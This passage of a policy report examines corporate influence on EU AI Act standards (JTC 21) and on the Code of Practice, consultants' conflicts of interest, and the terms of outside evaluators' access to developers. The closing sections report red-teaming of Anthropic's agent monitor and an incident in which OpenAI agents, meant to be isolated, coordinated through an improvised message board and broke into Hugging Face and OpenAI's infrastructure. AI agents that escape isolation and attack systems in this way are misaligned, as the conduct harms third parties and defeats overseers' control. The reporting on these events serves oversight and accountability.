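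The dispute over quality management shows both the value and the limits of this head start. An expert who sits on both committees said that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. The ISO/IEC definition of risk would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only what fitted the AI Act, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. The companies did not get what they wanted, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected the delay was deliberate, though arguing over a text that fits the law badly would have taken time anyway.

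### Several delegations, one employer

The working groups write the text, but national delegations vote on it and make the strategic decisions. Each of the 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC forms its position in a national "mirror committee" of local companies, researchers and others.

A multinational with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees. One expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that seven people from different countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw employees of one company defend each other's comments from different delegations. Where a company has no office, it can pay a consultant, who does not have to name the client publicly.

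Meetings identify speakers only by name and country, so the other members may not realise that experts from different countries work for the same company. One company's opinion can therefore look like agreement among seven countries.

Few national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees. In the three committees that Corporate Europe Observatory examined, industry held more than half the places, including 30 of the 52 listed in the Netherlands. Civil society held 4% of the places in the French committee and two of the 89 in the UK, whose standards body still belongs to the European system. Attendance may be more lopsided than membership. An officer in one national committee said about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

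Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The Irish standards body co-hosted a full meeting of JTC 21 with Microsoft in the company's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the meeting in Turin that November. The European Commission defended the Dublin meeting in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), noting that national bodies take turns to host and choose the venue, and that the next meeting took place at a university in Bath.

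A head of delegation must keep to the position agreed at home, which limits the post's power. The head can still shape that position beforehand, and a well-timed question in the meeting can lead other delegations to object. Corporate Europe Observatory documents this kind of access better than its results. It describes a failed attempt to have ISO/IEC 42001 adopted, but does not trace any clause from a company's proposal into a European standard. It could hardly have done so, because the drafts were confidential and the committee had not finished any of the standards the Commission had requested.

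### Enquiry, vote and assessment

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Anyone can read the text and comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote on it. This is normally the first chance for people outside the committee to see the draft. One JTC 21 draft, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, was open for 12 weeks in late 2025. Newcomers have only the enquiry period to work out the reasons for each clause, which a company that helped write the draft already knows. The normal procedure then ends with a second vote, the Formal Vote, on the revised text.

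The Commission assesses the finished standard with its own staff, and it has also watched the drafting closely. Seven officials have registered as observers, though two are less active, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together. Their checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible. These requirements are a good defence against vague wording, which companies would presumably favour if they want rules that are hard to enforce.

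The European Commission's power to reject standards is a weaker defence against a precise but lenient standard than against one with no adequate test. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating the standard-setting process, the Commission wrote that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. Suppose two tests for bias both satisfy the AI Act, but twice as many products pass one as the other. Under the Commission's account of its powers, it could not insist on the stricter test, so the standards committee would choose between them.

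Member states and the European Parliament can object even after the Commission has cited a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. It can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. That power could push JTC 21 to do better work, much as an agency's own expertise does in Agrell and Gautier's model. But the Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications at that stage, and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

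### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory estimated the membership from LinkedIn and other public sources. It found 143 people who claimed to be involved or whom others described as involved.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
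| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. The European Commission later cited a different result, from a questionnaire on diversity that a task group within JTC 21 sent to the experts in March 2025. The Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half, but it did not give a figure for each group, the number of replies or the response rate. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login.

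Both counts are incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the search missed at least 57. If the total were exactly 200, companies and consultancies could make up between 39% of the committee (if none of the missing experts worked for them) and 68% (if all of them did). The search may overstate the business share, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee and a civil servant has no such incentive. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore seems optimistic in seeing no reason to think that some groups list their membership online more often than others.

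The questionnaire could instead overstate the share of experts from outside companies and consultancies. A trade union representative chairs the task group that ran it, and people who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to answer. Suppose JTC 21 had 110 experts from companies and consultancies and 90 others. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second replied, the others would make up 55% of the replies but only 45% of the committee.

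The meaning of "independent" could make an even larger difference. A self-employed consultant might choose this label even if a technology company pays for the work. In Corporate Europe Observatory's data, only 38% of the 143 people worked directly for companies. If every consultant had answered the questionnaire as an independent, the other 62% would have counted as coming from outside industry. The committee's membership may therefore have been much the same in both counts.

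The Commission's statements suggest that the first count is more accurate. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority of participants, and the committee is unlikely to have changed much in the two months before the questionnaire. But a business majority does not mean that a few very large companies dominate by numbers. More than half of the company representatives that Corporate Europe Observatory found worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American firms, and civil society had as many representatives. The case that the largest companies dominate depends on how many meetings they attend and how many delegations they can join, and the evidence for that comes mainly from interviews with a little over ten people.

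### Industry's expertise and its paid critics

The Commission defends the strong industry presence by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This argument is persuasive for questions such as how to log a system's decisions, because engineers must be able to apply the standard. It is weaker for questions such as how much bias is acceptable, because knowing how to measure bias does not tell an engineer how much the public should tolerate. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

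For this reason, the EU pays for critics to take part. A 2012 regulation gives four kinds of interest a right to representation in European standard-setting, and the EU funds one organisation for each. The European Commission reported these average yearly grants, which cover all of the organisations' standards work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
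|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million | Chairs the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness |

The representatives take an active part in the work, as do smaller groups such as 5Rights and Algorithm Audit. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing to the quality management standard from the beginning, and CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes ETUC's work on that standard and the one on risk management. The EU also funds individual experts through its StandICT programme. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page for the quality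 management standard lists one of its fellows as convenor, the person who runs the drafting group.

They have no vote, however. They can try to win over the national delegations, but ETUC pointed out in slides for a January 2026 event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), that it does not have 34 experts, one for each national member. It rarely uses its formal right to give an opinion on a draft, which it called "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". In the European Commission's survey of how national standards bodies work, *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 8 of the 14 member states that answered had no contact person to help small companies, societal groups or academics take part.

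Money also limits participation, though the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system concluded that EU funding mostly offset the four organisations' costs. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. A participant from one non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents, while some company experts had worked on standards for twenty years. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) called the whole system ill-equipped to deal with AI's risks to consumers.

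The four organisations do not all oppose large companies. Small companies may resent a standard based on Microsoft's paperwork, but they also want compliance to be cheap, so SBS could side with Microsoft against a costly safety test. Krishna and Morgan's result on opposed experts is a stronger argument for funding the consumer and union representatives than for funding SBS, because they are more likely to want a stricter rule. They also sit in the working groups and can read the drafts, so they are better informed than most outside critics of frontier developers.

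### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission answered that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Yet the Commission had said in January that CEN-CENELEC uploads the minutes to its platform after each meeting, and five officials from the Commission's AI Office have access to the committee's folders there. The law may distinguish between being able to read a document and holding it, but that distinction keeps the minutes from the public. The platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The contact details on the list may reveal some employers, but the Commission has no reliable way to find out how many experts work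 for the same company.

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants declare their clients, and balance the interests represented. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of members with their affiliations.

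Much of the dispute concerned two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court required the Commission to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that these standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies giving people access to them. Anjinho found it hard to reconcile these judgments with the Commission's statement in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how.

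In its reply of February 2026, the Commission now accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after drafting, but it defended the confidentiality rules. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, and that the 2024 judgment therefore does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their national members.

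The confidentiality rules are strict, though narrower than critics sometimes imply. Members should not pass working documents to anyone outside the bodies involved. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the code of conduct as forbidding participants from revealing who else takes part. In the fuller wording given in the Commission's reply, this ban applies when a participant uses information that is not in the official minutes, and disclosure is allowed with consent. Even so, one non-profit participant believed the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee. CEN and CENELEC have published more than usual about JTC 21, including a dashboard of its projects and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

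The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good objection to adopting all the rules, but not to publishing members' affiliations, since a Microsoft engineer could keep her seat if her employer were disclosed.

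In a letter dated 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts to include more groups. But she noted that the Court had never decided whether the public interest also covers minutes and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

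The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to include more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

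The decision clears only the Commission's supervision, because an ombudsman for EU institutions does not judge whether a private body wrote a good standard or whether companies distorted it. Outsiders cannot easily judge that either. Yackee and Yackee could study business influence on American rules because the comments and both versions of each rule were public. To do the same for JTC 21, outsiders would need the experts' comments, the names of their employers and the successive drafts. Any evidence that companies had captured a European standard would probably be in files that the public cannot read.

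### Faster drafting, late standards

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. By that autumn, most were far behind, so on 30 September the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work postponed new projects that the Commission had not requested. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes two stronger measures that the board adopted in mid-October. The first lets a draft that wins the vote at the public enquiry be published without a Formal Vote. In the second, the board asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts before sending them to the full working groups for information and final comments.

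Some experts in the working groups raised concerns, and JTC 21's chair drew up a plan that took them into account. The concerns are well founded, because dropping the Formal Vote means national bodies have no ballot on changes made after the enquiry. A small drafting group also gives more influence to those who write the text, and the experts who are "already active" are disproportionately those whose employers pay for their time. Much depends on who joins the group, since the few civil society experts on JTC 21 are also very active in its debates. Delay also does harm, especially to small companies, which are less able to pay lawyers to interpret the Act without a standard.

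In November 2025, only some of the drafts were nearly finished. The working group on quality management had agreed its text unanimously on 14 October, and the enquiry was due to run until 22 January 2026. The cybersecurity draft was with the Commission for a preview before its enquiry. The risk management group was still handling requests to reconsider parts of its text, while the groups on datasets and bias hoped to have working drafts in December.

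EN 18286, the quality management standard, was completed first. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records, exactly a year after the working group had agreed on the draft. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first standard for the AI Act that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. A company that follows it is presumed to conform only with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) appeared in late July.

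EN 18286 is also the kind of standard that worries critics most, because it governs a company's procedures and sets no limits on what a product may do. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. In this case, legislators chose that focus themselves when they wrote Article 17. The standards on bias and accuracy will be a better test of the committee, because writing them requires deciding what to measure and how well a system must perform.

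On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to reform the whole system. It would set clearer deadlines, increase transparency and small companies' participation, and cut the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) adds that standards bodies would have stronger duties to include civil society, academics and public authorities. Before a standard is complete, companies could also use some interim results to show that they comply with the law.

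That last change would help companies waiting for late standards, but it would weaken the Commission's answer to the Ombudsman, which defended secrecy on the ground that unfinished standards have no legal effect. If Parliament and the member states accept the proposal, some interim texts will have legal effect, and the case for letting the public see who wrote them will be much stronger.

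## Consultants hired by governments and companies

Consultants can influence a European rule at three points. The Commission may hire them to help prepare the rule, a company may pay them to represent it on a drafting committee, and the Commission may pay them to assess a finished standard. One firm can do more than one of these jobs. Ernst & Young (EY) has assessed earlier standards for the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory found that EY also has people on JTC 21 and works for several companies in the industry.

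### Who drafted the Code of Practice

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other developers must show compliance some other way. The Act required the Code to be finished by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law came into force. The Commission gave the job of preparing it to its AI Office, which it had set up only in January 2024.

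The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code, rather than writing it itself or having its consultants write it. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and more than half worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford and Oxford. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways to reduce risks, and governance inside companies. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024.

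The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. They presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in their own names and gave participants 19 days to comment. Unlike JTC 21, they did not need consensus, so they could and sometimes did adopt rules that most participants opposed.

Companies that develop general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that everyone else submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and that officials normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves. Sources said that the organisers never circulated the minutes they had promised from the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own,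 after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, by the Euronews journalist Kroet, reports that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. The separate workshops make this denial hard to accept. In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Developers were a small minority of the participants, but they had more time with the people writing the text.

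There were good reasons to meet developers separately. The AI Act allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up a code, while other groups may only "support" the process. The chairs also needed facts that only developers had, and they were free to meet anyone else who asked. But without minutes, outside experts could not correct claims that developers had made in a workshop.

### The firms that helped the AI Office

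The Commission paid three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Their exact tasks are not public, so this account depends on unnamed people who dealt with them. These people told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisations handled communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. Wavestone declined to say what it did, citing its customers' privacy.

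A conflict of interest could most easily alter the text when consultants summarise comments. Suppose 300 organisations comment on whether outsiders should test models, with 240 in favour and 60 against. A summary that reports "differing views" would be accurate, but it would leave the chairs with a very different impression from one that gives the numbers. A consultant could leave the numbers out without meaning to help a client, because the companies' objections were more familiar. The chairs could read the original comments, but the first consultation alone drew 427 submissions.

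All three organisations had ties to developers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members, which included Google, Meta and Microsoft, paid €15,000–30,000 a year and could give input on its research priorities.

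According to an earlier news report, Wavestone had no clients that developed general-purpose models. That may have been true, since a firm that installs Copilot can be paid by the companies that use it rather than by Microsoft. But the firm would still have reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft and to dislike a rule that made Copilot harder to sell. A declaration of interests that covered only clients would leave out these incentives.

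The Commission had asked bidders to state any conflict of interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was important to know whether the firms had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked. He added that commercial ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and that the Commission has wide discretion in choosing contractors. He thought the arrangement was not illegal but could be politically problematic.

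In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, and that the Commission should reject contractors with such an interest. Kroet notes that the Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. The Commission had not answered the groups' follow-up questions before they complained, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

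No public reply from the Commission to the complaint itself is known, nor is any outcome. In spring 2026 the Ombudsman described three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, none of which concerned the consultancies, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Her November 2026 finding of no maladministration came in a separate case on AI standards and does not settle whether the Commission should have hired these firms.

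### What changed between drafts

The most disputed changes to the Code came between the second draft, in December 2024, and the third, in March 2025.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk, which developers of the most capable models must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Datasets obtained from others | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
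| Copyright infringement by the model | A ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Corporate Europe Observatory compared these changes with confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. Both companies had asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. Both had also objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft moved closer to their positions on both issues.

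This is better evidence of influence than a rule that happens to suit a company, because the papers record what the companies asked for. The identical wording may mean that Google and Microsoft coordinated directly, or that both copied a trade association's text. In either case, an official who received both papers should not have counted them as independent opinions.

But the chairs may have had other reasons for the changes. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The AI Office had added a note to the second draft pointing to this definition, and the third draft used the same test for optional risks. The chairs could have concluded that discrimination did not fit, since much simpler software can also discriminate. Politics had also changed. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology,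 promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

The chairs also needed developers to sign the Code, because a voluntary code that the largest developers rejected would have achieved little. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. But developers also had a reason to compromise, because the Commission could impose common rules if the Code failed.

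The US government also pressured the EU before the third draft appeared. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI. The same month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined large technology companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, and that the letter became public at the end of April.

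Nobody has traced any of these changes to the consultancies. The investigation documents their ties and some of their tasks but identifies no comment that they left out or misrepresented. The chairs presumably know why they changed each passage, but they signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

The evidence therefore only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's demands for proof of capture. The drafts moved towards the companies' positions, and the lobbying papers show that the companies wanted this. But the papers do not show how much of the change the lobbying caused, or that the earlier draft served the public better.

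The industry did not get everything it wanted. Technology trade bodies still objected to provisions on copyright, transparency and external risk assessments in the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The chairs delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, and 26 companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Leading members of the European Parliament judged that it kept the core protections despite intense lobbying.

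Comparing the final Code with the AI Act may be more useful than comparing its drafts, because only the Act has legal authority. A member of the European Parliament has complained of possible discrepancies between the two, including in the reporting of energy consumption. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records her request for an explanation. If the Code requires less than the Act, that would be stronger evidence of a bad outcome than any softening between drafts, though it still would not identify who caused it.

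### Clients without names

A client can pay a consultant to sit on a standards committee, and the other members may never learn who the client is. Most of the evidence that this happens in JTC 21 is anonymous testimony. Unnamed sources suggested to Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to speak for them on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. One source said the aim was to "stuff it with allies".

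The investigation does not identify any company that did this, any consultant who was paid or any clause that changed as a result. It found that Deloitte and EY each had several people on the committee, but could not determine which clients, if any, they represented. The interviewees who gave their names did not supply these details either. Camille Dornier, for example, described one company's own employees, not consultants.

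There is stronger evidence for the lack of disclosure than for companies' use of it. The European Ombudsman asked the European Commission how many members of JTC 21 represented private consultancies, and the Commission replied that it had no official statistics.

A consultant who keeps a client secret could affect a standard even if everything the consultant says is true. Suppose a maker of hiring software pays a consultant, who proposes that companies test for bias once, before selling a product, instead of every year. The consultant says that most companies already do this. Other members may take this as neutral advice from someone who has seen many companies from the inside. If they knew who was paying, they would be more likely to ask what annual tests find that the single test misses. In the formal models, too, a regulator that underestimates an adviser's bias makes larger errors than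 it expects.

Publishing each member's employer would reveal that an engineer works for Microsoft, but for a consultant it would show only the name of the consultancy. In their complaint about standards, the campaigners therefore asked separately for consultants to disclose their clients. There is precedent for this, since American lobbying firms already have to register each client by name. A consultancy with hundreds of clients could disclose only those that pay for its work on a particular standard.

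Consultancies also have their own interests. A firm that sells compliance advice may earn more from a long standard with many required documents than from a short one with a clear test, so it could favour paperwork that its clients would rather avoid. Other consultants may have no client and attend to learn the rules early and sell that knowledge later. Committee members would need to know what a consultant's firm sells, as well as who pays for them to attend.

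### Who checks the finished standard

Before the Commission cites a harmonised standard, someone has to compare it with the law. When the Commission lacks the expertise, it can pay external specialists, known as harmonised standards assessment (HAS) consultants, to do this. They follow a public checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and their findings inform the Commission's decision.

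A consultancy in this role may have clients waiting for the standard, or staff who helped write it. Either could make its assessor slower to object to a vague clause. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission about this risk in EY's case, and the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards.

The European Commission has since said it will use its own staff instead, from two units of the AI Office, with support from its Joint Research Centre. The officials who reviewed the drafts in February 2025 applied the consultants' checklist, so the review served as practice. The Commission concluded from the exercise that it had the necessary expertise, but it was assessing its own staff.

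Officials who attend a committee's meetings can point out serious faults while the drafters are still writing. When the Commission relied on external consultants instead, such faults commonly led to rejection or further revision after the committee had submitted its work.

The officials who observe JTC 21 have a different conflict of interest. Five of the seven belong to a unit that will also help to assess the finished standards. An official who has advised on a text for two years may find it awkward to reject, especially when the text is late and companies are waiting for it. This is less worrying than a commercial tie, because the official has no client to please. The Commission could reduce the problem by giving the final assessment to staff who did not follow the drafting.

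The checklist may also need adapting. One of its criteria is that a standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. That works for toys and machines. But Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, so a standard for that article has to cover how a company is organised.

The European Commission's best-known judgement on an AI standard, made separately from the February review, was that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17. The Commission had already explained in January 2025 that the ISO standard addresses risk to the organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights that the Act addresses.

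Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 500 qualified older applicants a year. Few of them find out why, so the company expects to pay only €40,000 in legal claims, while the software saves it €1 million. A manager who looks only at risk to the company could call the risk acceptable. Under the Act, the manager would also have to consider the harm to the 500 applicants.

The ruling went against what large American companies reportedly wanted, which shows that the Commission's staff can reject a text with strong industry support. It is weaker evidence on whether officials assess standards better than consultants do. The mismatch was visible in the definitions, and experts on JTC 21 had also noticed it, so an external consultant might well have reached the same conclusion. A standard that used the right definitions but set a lenient limit would be a harder test.

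### Why governments still hire them

The main argument for hiring consultants is speed. If it takes two hours to read and summarise one submission, the 427 responses to the first consultation on the Code would take one person 854 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The chairs published their first draft eight weeks after the consultation closed. A new office could not have recruited enough permanent officials in that time, and it would not have needed them all afterwards.

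Consultants also have skills that are scarce in government, and they see how a range of companies work. An adviser who has installed AI tools for 20 companies knows what records they keep and which checks their staff tend to skip, while an engineer from one developer knows this for a single company. This knowledge helps drafters judge whether a requirement is workable. Several small companies could in principle share a consultant on a standards committee, although Corporate Europe Observatory reports that such firms cannot afford specialist consultancies.

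This experience is hard to separate from the commercial ties. Wavestone knows how French companies use Copilot because it helped them adopt the product. If the Commission had refused every firm with a link to a large developer, it would probably have had few experienced bidders left. It could instead have limited what the firms did. A Microsoft partner can organise a meeting without much risk to the text, but officials could themselves have summarised the comments on Microsoft's future duties. Alternatively, the AI Office could have published the summaries so that commenters could check them.

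The AI Office wrote one related document entirely in-house, the template for public summaries of training data. Developers must use it whether or not they sign the Code. No consultant's commercial ties could affect the template, but its drafting was less open than the Code's. The AI Office presented its preliminary ideas to participants once and accepted written comments, whereas the Code went through three public drafts.

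## Outside evaluators with access to developers

Outside evaluators can sometimes go inside a developer and check its claims, which neither the Commission's consultants nor the chairs of the Code of Practice could do. For years they mostly tested models shortly before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company began using outside evaluators with GPT-4, and their tests of GPT-5 covered subjects including deception and offensive hacking. In 2026 a few evaluators began to examine the companies as well as the models, and some now have desks in a developer's offices.

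METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the best known of these evaluators. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has found problems that the companies had missed. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October also found several, according to METR's list of its work. But no legislation sets the terms of these evaluations, so the developer decides whom to let in, what they see and how much of it they may publish.

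### From a server log to the Senate

METR's work on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good example of how information gets out of a company. OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to study what its agents had done. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

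OpenAI limited METR to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. METR could therefore find out what the agents did but not how well OpenAI had responded. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the further access METR wants for a thorough investigation: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data.

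OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps, and they received the fullest set of transcripts only on the third visit. The extra time let them correct at least one mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring label in the messages, was a project stage, but learned on the last visit that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had organised much of the work. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

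METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It also commented on the draft, and METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers can see the redactions and paraphrases that METR marked, but they can't tell where the emphasis changed. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

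METR separated these stages more formally in an earlier exercise with several developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved the non-public facts it could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after that approval.

METR published its 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account in advance and did not vouch for it.

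**Use by officials.** A month later METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident. METR also gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer has little direct control at this stage, but its first decision still limits what officials can learn. A senator could not learn from METR's investigation whether OpenAI's fixes were adequate, because OpenAI had placed them outside the investigation's scope.

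The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it does not specify what this means. They note that evaluators' time, access to the model and information about it are often limited, which can make their results less reliable.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said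 it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

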